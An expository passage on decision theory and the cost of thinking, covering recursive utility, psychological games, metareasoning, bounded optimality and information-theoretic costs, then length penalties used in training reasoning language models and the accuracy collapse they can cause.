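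In more realistic models, growth depends on the state of the economy, and the equation for V is nonlinear. Epstein and Zin gave conditions for a unique solution, but these required bounded growth, so according to *Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utility Models in $L_p$* (2020) they do not apply to most models of asset prices. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, Borovička and Stachurski (2017) reduced the question to a single test value that combines impatience, growth and risk. The solution exists exactly when this value, which is a in the example above, is below 1.

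Their exact condition covers only economies whose states stay within bounds, and it excludes the cases where α or ρ equals 1. *Recursive Utility with Investment Gains and Losses* (2021) covers those cases for economies with finitely many states and adds the direct pleasure or pain of investment gains and losses, but its conditions are only sufficient. *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (2020) allows arbitrarily extreme states, but for some attitudes to risk and time it proves only that a solution exists, not that it is unique. More than forty years after Kreps and Porteus, economists were still working out when this quantity was well defined.

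### Expectations that confirm themselves

In recursive utility, today's value depends on tomorrow's, while in some other theories utility depends on beliefs about the choice a person is making. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1989) studied what they called psychological games, in which people's payoffs depend on what they believe, or on what they think others believe, as well as on what everyone does.

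In one of their examples, a woman is going to send a man either flowers or chocolates. He likes both equally, but she enjoys surprising him, so she will send whichever he doesn't expect. If he correctly predicted a definite plan, she would want to change it. The only equilibrium, meaning a combination of plans and beliefs that fit each other, is for her to choose at random with equal probabilities and for him to expect exactly that. Randomising makes an equilibrium possible here, just as smoothing gave a solution to the rule that had none. In an ordinary game where only one person acts, that person always has a best option and never needs to randomise. If the woman liked to fulfil his expectations instead, there would be three equilibria: always flowers, always chocolates, and an even chance of each.

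Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2006) applied the idea to a single person's expectations of herself. In their theory, people feel gains and losses relative to what they recently expected, and losses weigh more than gains. A personal equilibrium is a plan that a person would carry out if she expected to, and there can be several such plans.

A shopper values a pair of shoes at 60, and they cost 70. In addition to the value of the shoes and the money, her utility includes every gain relative to her expectations at its full size and every loss at twice its size.

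| She expected | Score if she buys | Score if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| to buy | −10 | 70 − 120 = −50 |
| not to buy | −10 + 60 − 140 = −90 | 0 |

If she expected to buy the shoes, she pays 70 for something worth 60 to her, because going home without them would feel like a loss. She keeps her money if she didn't expect to buy them, because then spending it would feel like a loss. Both plans are personal equilibria, as they are at any price from 40 to 90. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people settle on the equilibrium they like best. At a price of 70, she would choose not to buy, which scores 0, while buying scores −10. In this example, this restores the sensible rule of buying when the price is below 60, but it assumes that the shopper can choose her expectations from among the consistent ones.

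### Beliefs that bend

People who enjoy their expectations may also have a reason to protect them from evidence. Suppose a man thinks his sister has a 25% chance of surviving, and a free test would tell him for certain whether she will but could not change her treatment. While he waits, his enjoyment equals the square root of his estimate. Without the test it is √0.25 = 0.5. With the test it will be 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, which averages 0.25, so he refuses the test. I. J. Good's theorem shows that an ordinary expected utility maximiser never has a reason to turn down free evidence. The brother has one because the square root function is curved. If his enjoyment equalled his estimate, the test would make no difference on average, because an honest reasoner's estimate after a test must on average equal the estimate before it.

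Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) developed a general two-period theory of such feelings. Pope and Selten explain that in this theory, utility depends only on a person's emotional state in each period, and the first state can depend on the probabilities of the second. The second doesn't depend on the first, so the theory isn't circular. They doubt an axiom that makes the utilities of the two periods add up. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone is hopeful and then happy, or gloomy and then sad. Under another arrangement, it decides whether she is hopeful and then sad, or gloomy and then happy. In each period, the chances of the moods are the same under both arrangements, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent between them, but anyone who particularly hates disappointment would not be.

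All of this assumes that the person's beliefs are honest. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) dropped that assumption. In their theory of optimal expectations, people have the beliefs that make them best off on average, given the true probabilities. Optimism gives them pleasure in advance but leads them to make worse decisions.

In a much simplified version, a woman starts a business whose true chance of success is 0.3, and she believes that it is b. Her belief gives her a pleasure of 0.2b, and the decisions she bases on it reduce her utility by (b − 0.3)². If she believes 0.4 instead of 0.3, she gains 0.02 in pleasure and loses 0.01 through bad decisions. This is the best belief for her to have. At 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.04, so she does no better than with an accurate belief. The pleasure grows in proportion to the error, but the loss grows with its square, since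 a slightly wrong plan is nearly as good as the best one. Some optimism therefore always leaves her better off than an accurate belief would.

The objective now rewards her estimation error of −0.1. The equation c = m + a·c gave no such reward, because c was the true expected utility and wishful thinking could not raise it. The incentive appears when the objective contains the agent's own estimate and something other than evidence can move that estimate. The arrangement also depends on the businesswoman not noticing it. She plans as if 0.4 were simply the chance of success, and if she found out that she believed it partly because it was pleasant, she would have good reason to go back to 0.3. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore fix her beliefs at the start, before she makes any decisions and outside her own reasoning.

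## Charging an agent for its own thinking

Halpern and Pass (2014) describe a one-player game in *Algorithmic Rationality*. The player is given a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. She wins $2 for a correct answer, loses $1000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. Game theorists usually ignore the effort of calculation, which implies that she should always work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people with a pencil would do so for 91 but pass on a thirty-digit number, because the extra dollar wouldn't be worth the work.

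Guessing doesn't help. About 3% of odd thirty-digit numbers are prime, so a player who says "composite" without checking loses about $27 on average. (Beyond about 870 digits, primes are so rare that a blind "composite" is worth more than passing, though Halpern and Pass don't mention this.)

The agents in the earlier sections calculated their expected utilities without any penalty. If an agent is penalized for its calculations, a natural objective is the utility of its actions minus the penalty for working out which actions to take. This objective is self-referential because it refers to the agent's own computation.

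### What a calculation is worth

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed choosing calculations in the same way as other actions, by what they can be expected to achieve. Reasoning about which calculations to perform and when to stop is metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation. It is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, if the agent performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of the computing. When no computation has positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best. For a single calculation c, after which the agent will act, the definition becomes

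VOC(c) = E[ EU of the best action after c ] − EU of the best action before c − cost(c)

The cost is usually time or energy, according to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024).

Suppose the player with the thirty-digit number can test it only by dividing it by 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and each division costs her half a cent. If a prime divides her number, she knows it is composite and gets $2 instead of the $1 for passing. If no smaller prime has divided it, the chance that the prime p does is very nearly 1/p. Dividing by p therefore earns her an average of about 100/p − 0.5 cents, after subtracting the cost of the division.

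| Next prime to try | Expected gain (cents) | Cost (cents) | Value of the division (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 0.5 | 32.8 |
| 29 | 3.45 | 0.5 | 2.95 |
| 101 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.490 |
| 199 | 0.503 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 211 | 0.474 | 0.5 | −0.026 |

If she has tried every prime up to 199 without success, she should stop and pass. A player who follows this rule finds a factor about 79% of the time. On average, she spends about 7 cents and ends up with about $1.73.

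She only has to look one step ahead, because each division is worth less than the one before. Other problems require looking further ahead. Suppose a firm is thinking of moving, and the rent and the transport costs are each equally likely to save it 1 or lose it 3. Moving has an expected value of −2, and staying has a value of 0. Working out the rent alone can't make moving the better choice, because even if the rent saves the firm 1, the expected value of moving only rises to 0. The same is true of the transport costs. If each calculation costs 0.1, doing just one has a value of −0.1. But working out the rent, and then the transport costs if the rent is good, has an expected value of 0.35.

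An exact answer requires looking ahead through every possible sequence of calculations, which is usually far too much work. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common approximation that values each calculation as if the agent would stop right after it. This approximation would keep the firm where it is.

An agent can sometimes use a simple rule to decide when to stop revising its answer. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Hammar and colleagues treated revising one's own answer as a stopping problem and derived a stopping threshold that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. The same paper cites a less encouraging result by Fan and colleagues, who gave language models that reason before answering a shared budget for several questions worth different numbers of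 points. The point values had only a weak effect on how the models divided the budget.

The formula for VOC can also go wrong if the agent's reasoning is biased. Suppose the brother in the penicillin example does a faulty calculation that raises his estimate for whatever he already plans to do, from 0.9 to 0.95. The formula counts this as a gain of 0.05, although his decision and his sister's chances are the same. He can avoid the mistake by using his new estimates to value both the old choice and the new one. The gain is then zero, because the choice hasn't changed. If thinking doesn't shift an agent's estimates on average, the two methods give the same expected gain.

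Charging for computation also changes the value of information. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Someone offers to reveal the first 20. This information is worth nothing by the usual calculation, because it doesn't change the probability of any possible secret. An agent that could compute for free wouldn't need the hint, because it could try all the combinations. But if each try costs a hundredth of a cent, opening the safe costs about $55 million on average without the hint and about $52 with it, so the hint is worth nearly $1,000,000.

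### The regress

The player who divides by primes up to 199 gains 73 cents over passing, but if finding that rule took her a dollar's worth of time, she should have passed at once. She could have tried to work out beforehand whether looking for a rule was worthwhile, but that would have taken time too.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the difficulty in general form. An agent wants the policy π with the highest utility U(π), but finding it is too much work. So it decides to maximise

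U(π) − C(π)

where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. If we write U′(π) for this difference, the agent's new task is to maximise U′ over the same set of policies. This is an optimisation of the same kind as before, with a cost C′ of its own. Subtracting C′ produces another problem, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem at each level is typically harder than the one below.

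The second complaint matters because it affects whether the total computation is finite. If each level took half as much computation as the one below, infinitely many levels would take only twice as much as the first, but if each level takes more than the one below, the total is infinite.

If the value of C for every policy is a matter of fact, every policy has a definite U − C score, and at least one policy in any finite set has the highest. The regress arises when the agent has to find that policy itself and the search also counts toward C.

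*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) uses the name "Hamlet's problem" for the difficulty of knowing when one has thought enough. It accepts that reasoning at the highest level won't be optimal. People surely do the same, and some thinking about thinking, or metareasoning, can still be worth the effort. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent that is already good at reasoning will probably do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because without it the agent would have reached the same solution with less computation. But a moderate amount can be better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

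Some recent evidence supports a moderate amount of metareasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested language-model agents that had an explicit stage for deciding what work to do next. On four benchmarks and with three models, these agents did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. The paper also notes that in longer runs this decision "becomes work in its own right". Engineers have therefore built useful metareasoning despite the regress, but no one can claim that the result is the best possible.

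### Following the regress to its limit

The economist Barton Lipman investigated whether the regress converges to a fixed point. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes the regress he started from as a sequence of choices. At each stage the agent can act or compute more, and if it computes, it faces a similar choice again.

Economists often assume that an agent with limited reasoning chooses the best procedure for making a decision. This seems inconsistent, since an agent that can find the best procedure isn't very limited. Choosing a procedure is also a decision, which leads to a regress of deciding how to decide. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that continuing this regress beyond every finite level produces a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its own perceptions.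 In such a model the agent must choose the option it perceives as best, because the options already account for any doubt about whether to think more.

This makes the economist's assumption consistent, but it doesn't give the agent a procedure for reaching the limit. An agent with poor perceptions may still choose badly and be unable to see its mistakes.

### Choosing a program instead of a calculation

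In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) assign the problem to someone other than the agent. They first compare several standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which no real agent can do in an interesting environment. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started deliberating, so a chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

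I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian interpret this as finding the best combination of calculations and action for each decision, and object that finding it may be harder than the original decision. Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to programs. For a given machine M and a set of environments E, the best program is

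l* = the program l that runs on M and has the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs l in those environments. A chess program that thinks too long loses on time, and V includes that loss. The program doesn't have to contain a utility function or estimate the cost of its own thinking. The utility function belongs to the designer's problem.

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold at most 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must be the best. The agent's estimation errors are not part of the definition of the best program, and they matter only through their effect on what the agent does.

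Russell and Subramanian work out several small cases, using a machine that sorts letters by reading the addresses. It has three rules for doing so. Suppose the fast one takes 2 seconds and gives answers worth 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and gives answers worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and gives answers worth 0.7. A program runs one or more of these rules in order and uses the best answer it has when time runs out. The right program depends on how time matters:

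| Program | Deadline after 6 seconds | Each second costs 0.05 | Deadline at a random moment within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rule | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Medium rule | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow rule | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Once the designer has chosen the program, the sorter just runs it. It never asks whether more thought would be worthwhile.

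This approach makes sense only if the program has to deal with many situations. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with another version of their primality game, in which testing a number lowers the player's payoff by 2. A player who doesn't know which number she will get should use a program that always passes. But for any particular number, the best program prints the right answer without doing any calculation, and the player can choose that program only if she already knows the answer. Averaging over many numbers rules out this kind of cheating, since no small program can store all the answers.

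The designer still has to search through all those programs for the best one. That is a huge task, and Russell and Subramanian joke that they aren't ready to name the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. The designer also has to decide when to stop searching, so the regress remains at the design stage. It is often less of a problem there, because the designer does the work once and the program may make millions of decisions.

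A more recent theory counts some of that computation against the agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and maximises expected reward without counting its own computation. Even an environment with a short description can take a lot of computation to predict, but since AIXI's computation isn't counted, it gains nothing by doing that work once and reusing the results. The paper measures the difficulty of a task by the length of the shortest extra input that would let the agent perform well enough within a fixed budget of work. It then compares whole future courses of action, including the computation the agent uses to choose what to construct and keep. This doesn't restart the regress, because each course has a single total that already includes the choosing,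 though someone still has to compare the courses.

### Costs measured in information

Ortega and colleagues conclude from the regress that an agent can never take full account of its own resources for thinking. In their model, the agent tries only to maximise U, runs out of time at a moment it can't foresee, and acts on the best policy it has found. To an outside observer, it looks as if the agent deliberately maximised U − C.

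To find the form of C, they treat thinking as a search in which the agent draws options at random until it hits a target. If the target makes up a fraction p of the options, this takes 1/p draws on average. They require the cost to depend continuously on p and on nothing else, to be higher when p is smaller, and to add up when the agent narrows down its options in stages. Only positive multiples of −log p meet these conditions. From this they derive an objective that they call free energy, after a similar formula in physics:

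F(P) = sum over x of P(x)·U(x) − (1/α) × sum over x of P(x)·log( P(x)/Q(x) )

Here Q(x) is the probability that the agent would choose x without thinking, P(x) is the probability after thinking, and α sets the penalty for thinking, which is smaller when α is higher. The first sum is ordinary expected utility. The second measures how far thinking has moved P from Q. Exactly one P maximizes the score, the one proportional to Q(x)·e^(αU(x)).

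Suppose the brother has no initial leaning towards giving penicillin or withholding it, and α is 5. The utilities are still 0.9 and 0.3.

| Probability of giving the drug | Expected utility | Information cost | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no thinking) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 0.953 (best) | 0.872 | 0.100 | 0.771 |
| 1 (certainty) | 0.900 | 0.139 | 0.761 |

Under this objective, he should withhold the drug about one time in twenty, because the penalty for removing the last bit of doubt is greater than the benefit.

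Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, object that an agent that finds it hard to maximise U now faces the problem of maximising F instead, which "may even be more difficult to solve". If solving it also takes resources, the regress returns. Braun helped to develop the theory they are criticising.

They suggest treating the formula as a description of behaviour that the agent produces some other way. For instance, the brother could toss a coin and give the drug if the coin favours giving it. If the coin favours withholding the drug, he withholds it one time in twenty and otherwise tosses again. He then gives the drug with probability 0.953 without calculating an information cost. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure like this for very large sets of options. In their simulation with a million policies, the agent drew policies at random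 until it accepted one. The number it inspected depended on α and on how the utilities were distributed, but not on how many policies there were.

If we read the theory this way, nobody has to solve the replacement problem. The drawback is that the agent sometimes makes a bad choice, and the procedure's designer has to choose α.

Gottwald and Braun also point out that the information cost depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. An agent looking for one item in a million by blind search needs a million draws on average. If it can first find the right group among a thousand groups of a thousand, then search within that group, it needs only about 2,000. The information cost is the same for both methods, although blind search takes 500 times as long. The theory also has no rule for weighing several resources, such as time, memory and power, against each other. Its cost term works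 best as a rough stand-in for a single resource that is used in much the same way each time.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

This section has so far considered a single agent. When several agents are charged for their thinking, the game they play can have no solution, even if each agent's objective is well defined.

In Halpern and Pass's machine games, each player chooses a program, and the program chooses a move. A player's utility can depend on everyone's moves and on the complexity of everyone's programs, which may be their running time, memory use or length. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of programs in which no player would do better by changing only their own program.

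Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both to choose each move with probability 1/3. Now suppose that using a program that always plays the same move lowers a player's utility by 1, and using one that randomises lowers it by 2.

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which Ann randomises. Before costs, her expected payoff is a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each earn against Bob's program.
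2. At least one of those moves earns at least the average. Ann could always play that move and pay 1 instead of 2, so she would gain at least 1 by switching. Therefore she doesn't randomise in any equilibrium, and neither does Bob.
3. That leaves programs that always play the same move. In any such pair, at least one player isn't winning. He or she could switch to the move that beats the other's, at no extra cost. So there is no equilibrium of this kind either.

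The argument works for any extra charge on randomising, however small. Halpern and Pass note that an approximate equilibrium always exists, in which nobody can gain more than ε by switching strategies. But with charges of 1 and 2, ε must be at least 1, as much as the prize for winning.

Rock-paper-scissors can lack an exact equilibrium even without a direct charge for randomising. Suppose players are charged only for computation beyond the first 10,000 steps, and they randomise by tossing fair coins. After T tosses there are 2^T equally likely sequences, which can't be divided into three equal groups. A program that always finishes within a fixed time must therefore favour some moves slightly, and an opponent can exploit this. A player could get exact thirds by tossing two coins, assigning a move to each of three results, and tossing again on the fourth, two tails. But this program has a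 tiny chance of running past 10,000 steps. Always playing the same move avoids any charge, so a player can gain by switching to it from a program that might incur one. In practice this hardly matters, because if both players stop after 10,000 tails in a row and play rock, neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists again if there is no charge for randomising. They assume a finite set of programs that don't randomise, finitely many possible inputs, and payoffs and probabilities that a computer can calculate to any accuracy. Players can then choose among the programs at random and are charged only for the one that runs. In rock-paper-scissors, each player is then charged 1, and choosing each move with equal probability is an equilibrium again. Following the game theorist Robert Aumann, one can also interpret Ann's probabilities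 as Bob's uncertainty about which fixed program she uses. Nobody has to randomise in that case, so it is reasonable not to charge for randomising.

Charging players for computation can also create an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get −3 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player −5. If they play a fixed number of rounds with no charge for computation, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. Tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the final round and then defect, which requires keeping count of the rounds. If the game lasts 50 rounds and each round's payoff counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, defecting at the end gains only about 0.01. If the charge for the memory needed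 to keep count is larger than that gain, tit for tat is an equilibrium, provided that programs can see the last move without remembering it.

This explanation is attractive because people do often cooperate in such games, but Halpern and Pass acknowledge that suitable costs can make any strategies a computer can carry out into an equilibrium. Tversky's complaint about an unrestricted cost of gambling applies here too, since the cost has to be established independently of the behaviour it explains. Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment that shows players a counter of the remaining rounds. If the players then cooperate less, keeping count probably had a cost for them.

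Running a program lowers a player's utility, but finding out which program is best does not. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this and say the model suits people who already have enough experience to know how the programs behave. The model avoids the regress by assuming that the players have this experience. In their conclusion, Halpern and Pass sketch a version in which each player begins with a few familiar programs, one of which is "thinking" and may produce more programs or better estimates. A player can stop thinking and act at any time. This seems more realistic, though a player still has to judge when she has enough alternatives.

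### Real costs and added penalties

The player who pays half a cent for each division has less money afterwards, and ordinary expected utility theory can handle this if the outcomes include the money. Russell and Subramanian treat time in the same way. A deadline affects how much an action is worth at different moments, and their examples of a steady cost include keeping a taxi waiting. Halpern and Pass (2008) point out in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, an earlier draft of their theory, that a player may need to solve a problem before a rival does. All of these agents can be indifferent to computation itself and still limit it to avoid a bill, a missed deadline or a lost race.

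Disliking computation in itself is a different preference. Someone may find mental arithmetic unpleasant even with plenty of time and nothing else to do. That dislike is a terminal value, and it isn't irrational. But a designer who subtracts a charge for computing from a machine's objective usually has no such dislike. The charge stands for time, energy or money, so it can go wrong in the same ways as the penicillin bonus.

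A penalty for thinking may count the harm of delay twice. Suppose a man can give his sister a drug now, with a 0.80 chance of survival, or spend an hour checking the dose, which would give her a 0.84 chance after allowing for the harm done by the delay. He should check. But if he also subtracts 0.05 for thinking because delay is dangerous, checking scores 0.79, so he gives her the drug at once and her chance of survival is 0.80 instead of 0.84.

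The charge may also go out of date. Suppose the real price of a division falls from 0.5 cents to 0.05, so the player should now try every prime up to 1,999. If her objective still contains the old charge, she will keep stopping at 199 and lose about 4 cents per game, even if she knows the new price.

Some recent engineering papers handle this well. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on agents that operate computer programs through the screen, measures reasoning, tool use and checking by how much they delay the whole task, and treats more computation as useful only if it leads to better action. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving each request for information a fixed penalty. In its model, the penalty rises with network traffic and the delay so far, and the agent compares the current penalty with what it expects to learn. An agent with such a model can adapt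 its behaviour to new conditions while its goals stay the same.

An objective need not include limits on computing. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) leaves the agent's initial beliefs and utility function as they are, and examines whether any practical algorithm can carry out the choices they recommend. Psychologists who practise resource-rational analysis instead judge a way of thinking by how well it balances the quality of decisions against the drawbacks of deliberation, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains. For people, those drawbacks may include the unpleasantness of the effort as well as the time it takes. An observer who sees only that someone stopped thinking early can't tell which mattered. Giving the person more time would help, because someone who was merely in a hurry would then think for longer.

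## Length penalties in the training of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train these models largely on problems with checkable answers, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The working consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes computing time to produce. But a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model writes 50 tokens or 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked one reasoning model how much 1 + 1 is, and it wrote more than a page before it reached the answer.

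Many developers now subtract a per-token penalty from the reward. The reward then refers to the model's own computation, but it still has a definite value for every answer, because a program can count the tokens.

### A price for each token

In the simplest version, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a fixed penalty for each token. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, the model is right 90% of the time if it writes 8,000 tokens and 50% of the time if it writes 1,000.

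| Price per thousand tokens | Average reward for 8,000 tokens | Average reward for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Long answers win as long as the price is below about 0.057.

To set the length penalty correctly, the trainer must know what a correct answer is worth to the user. If a thousand tokens cost 1 cent, a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens suits a user who values a correct answer at 50 cents, and a penalty of 0.1 suits one who values it at 10 cents. Training then fixes the trainer's estimate in the model. A model trained with a penalty of 0.1 will give short answers even to the user who values a correct answer at 50 cents. After paying for the tokens, he gains 24 cents per question from short answers, but would gain 37 cents from long ones. The model will also keep writing short answers if tokens become cheaper.

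*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out a common variant that penalizes tokens only in correct answers and gives every wrong answer 0. The penalty must stay small, because at 0.1 per thousand tokens, a correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens scores below zero, and the model would score higher by getting the question wrong.

### Penalties that follow the model's own average

A fixed price is only one option. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) contrasts penalties that start at a fixed threshold, such as 4,000 tokens, with penalties that compare each answer with others the model has written to the same question. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, made such comparisons. For each question they sampled several answers and added a length reward:

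length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest answer gets 0.5 if it is correct, and the longest gets −0.5. A wrong answer can lose points for length but never gains any for being short. Du and colleagues found that the length penalty slowed learning at first, so they started training without it and switched it on later. One of their models solved 60.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, using 3,272 tokens on average.

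The formula's penalty per token depends on the difference in length between the shortest and longest sampled answers. If the answers run from 1,000 to 9,000 tokens, an extra thousand tokens lower the reward by 0.125. If they run from 1,000 to 1,010, ten extra tokens lower it by 1.

Arora and Zanette compare each correct answer with the average length of the model's own correct answers to the same question. Their reward is

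reward = 1 − α·σ( (length − mean) / SD ) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

where SD is the standard deviation of those lengths, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the correct answers to some question average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A correct answer of average length scores 0.9, and one of 3,000 tokens scores 0.946. Later in training, the average falls to 2,000 and the standard deviation to 500. The same 3,000-token answer now scores 0.824, while an answer of average length still scores 0.9. If every correct answer became half as long, all the rewards would stay the same, so the reward cannot measure how many tokens the model has saved. The penalty for an extra token near the average is α/(4·SD), which doubles in this example from 0.05 to 0.1 per thousand tokens, although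 the cost of computing has not changed.

Only a loss of accuracy reliably stops this shrinking. Because α is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting, where the model can produce at least one correct answer to each question and training can give it any distribution of answers. The best model is then always right, and as brief as it can be. In practice, a model has to end its answer with no guarantee that it is right. With α at 0.2, a model that is right 90% of the time earns a higher average reward by shortening an answer by one standard deviation, even if this lowers its chance of being right to 86%.

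The measured losses in accuracy were small at moderate settings. Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), for only 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. With α at 0.1, the larger model's answers on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and it lost 1 percentage point of accuracy. With α at 0.2, its answers on AIME 2024 fell from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and it lost 2 points. The penalty caused only part of the shortening, because answers also became shorter when α was 0. Compared with that control, the model trained with α at 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems and 22% fewer on AIME, so it learned to shorten its answers most on the problems that needed the fewest tokens. At α = 0.4 the answers shrank quickly and accuracy fell further.

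### Two ways to collapse

Length penalties sometimes shorten the reasoning so far that the model can no longer solve problems it used to solve. This can happen because the penalty is too large or because the training procedure fails to maximise the reward. Two experiments from 2026 illustrate the difference.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, had 0.005 subtracted from its reward for every token. Lee and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and subtracted 0.3 for every 8,192 tokens. The last column below shows the result of applying each run's reward formula to its test results.

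| Model and test | Stage | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school maths | Start | 53.9% | 78 | 0.15 |
| | After 50 steps | 35.6% | 29 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | Start | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| | After 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| | After 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |

The first model became much less accurate, but its average reward rose. With a penalty of 5 points per thousand tokens, short, unreliable answers earn more reward, so a better training procedure would not help. The second model's reward rose at first, then fell below its starting level. These scores come from test questions, which may differ from the training questions, but they suggest that the size of the penalty was not the main problem.

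Lee and colleagues blame the training algorithm. They used the popular Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens. Their rewards differ by less than 0.0004, but after the division they become +1 and −1, the same values that a correct answer and a wrong one would get. The algorithm therefore pushes as hard for ten fewer tokens as for a correct answer, and reducing the length penalty makes no difference to this group.

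Lee and colleagues make the stronger claim that these numbers grow without limit as the lengths in a group become more similar. That doesn't follow from their own example, because with two answers the difference and the standard deviation shrink together and the ratio stays at 1. But the fact that the ratio doesn't shrink is enough to explain why a small length penalty can do so much damage. Arora and Zanette had noticed the same effect in groups where every answer is correct. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer gets √3 after the division by the standard deviation, whatever α is. They left out the division, and when they put it back, accuracy dropped sharply.

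In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, all eight runs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six runs without it. The closest comparison, between runs with a fixed bonus for short correct answers, is less decisive. All three runs collapsed when wrong answers also carried a length term, and one of two collapsed when they didn't. The formula printed for those three runs also has the opposite sign from the explanation and gives longer wrong answers a higher score. Still, *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) likewise concludes that Arora and Zanette's reward preserves accuracy better than the Kimi formula, which also shortens wrong answers.

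Accuracy fell most on the hard questions. By the end of training, the collapsed Qwen model's accuracy on a set of difficult competition problems had dropped from 76.4% to 40.2%, and its score on AIME 2025 had dropped from 30% to 0%.

### Budgets from the user

Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* (2025) lets the user decide how much the model writes. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training question, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. Their first model, L1-Exact, received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the requested number. This reward makes length a goal in its own right, since a model that finds the answer early has to keep writing to reach its target. It can also be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. If the user asks for 100 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores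 −0.17, and a wrong answer of 100 tokens scores 0.

They then trained L1-Exact further to produce L1-Max, which treats the number as an upper limit. Wrong answers score 0. Correct answers score 0.5 at the limit, up to 1 below it, and gradually less beyond it, down to 0.

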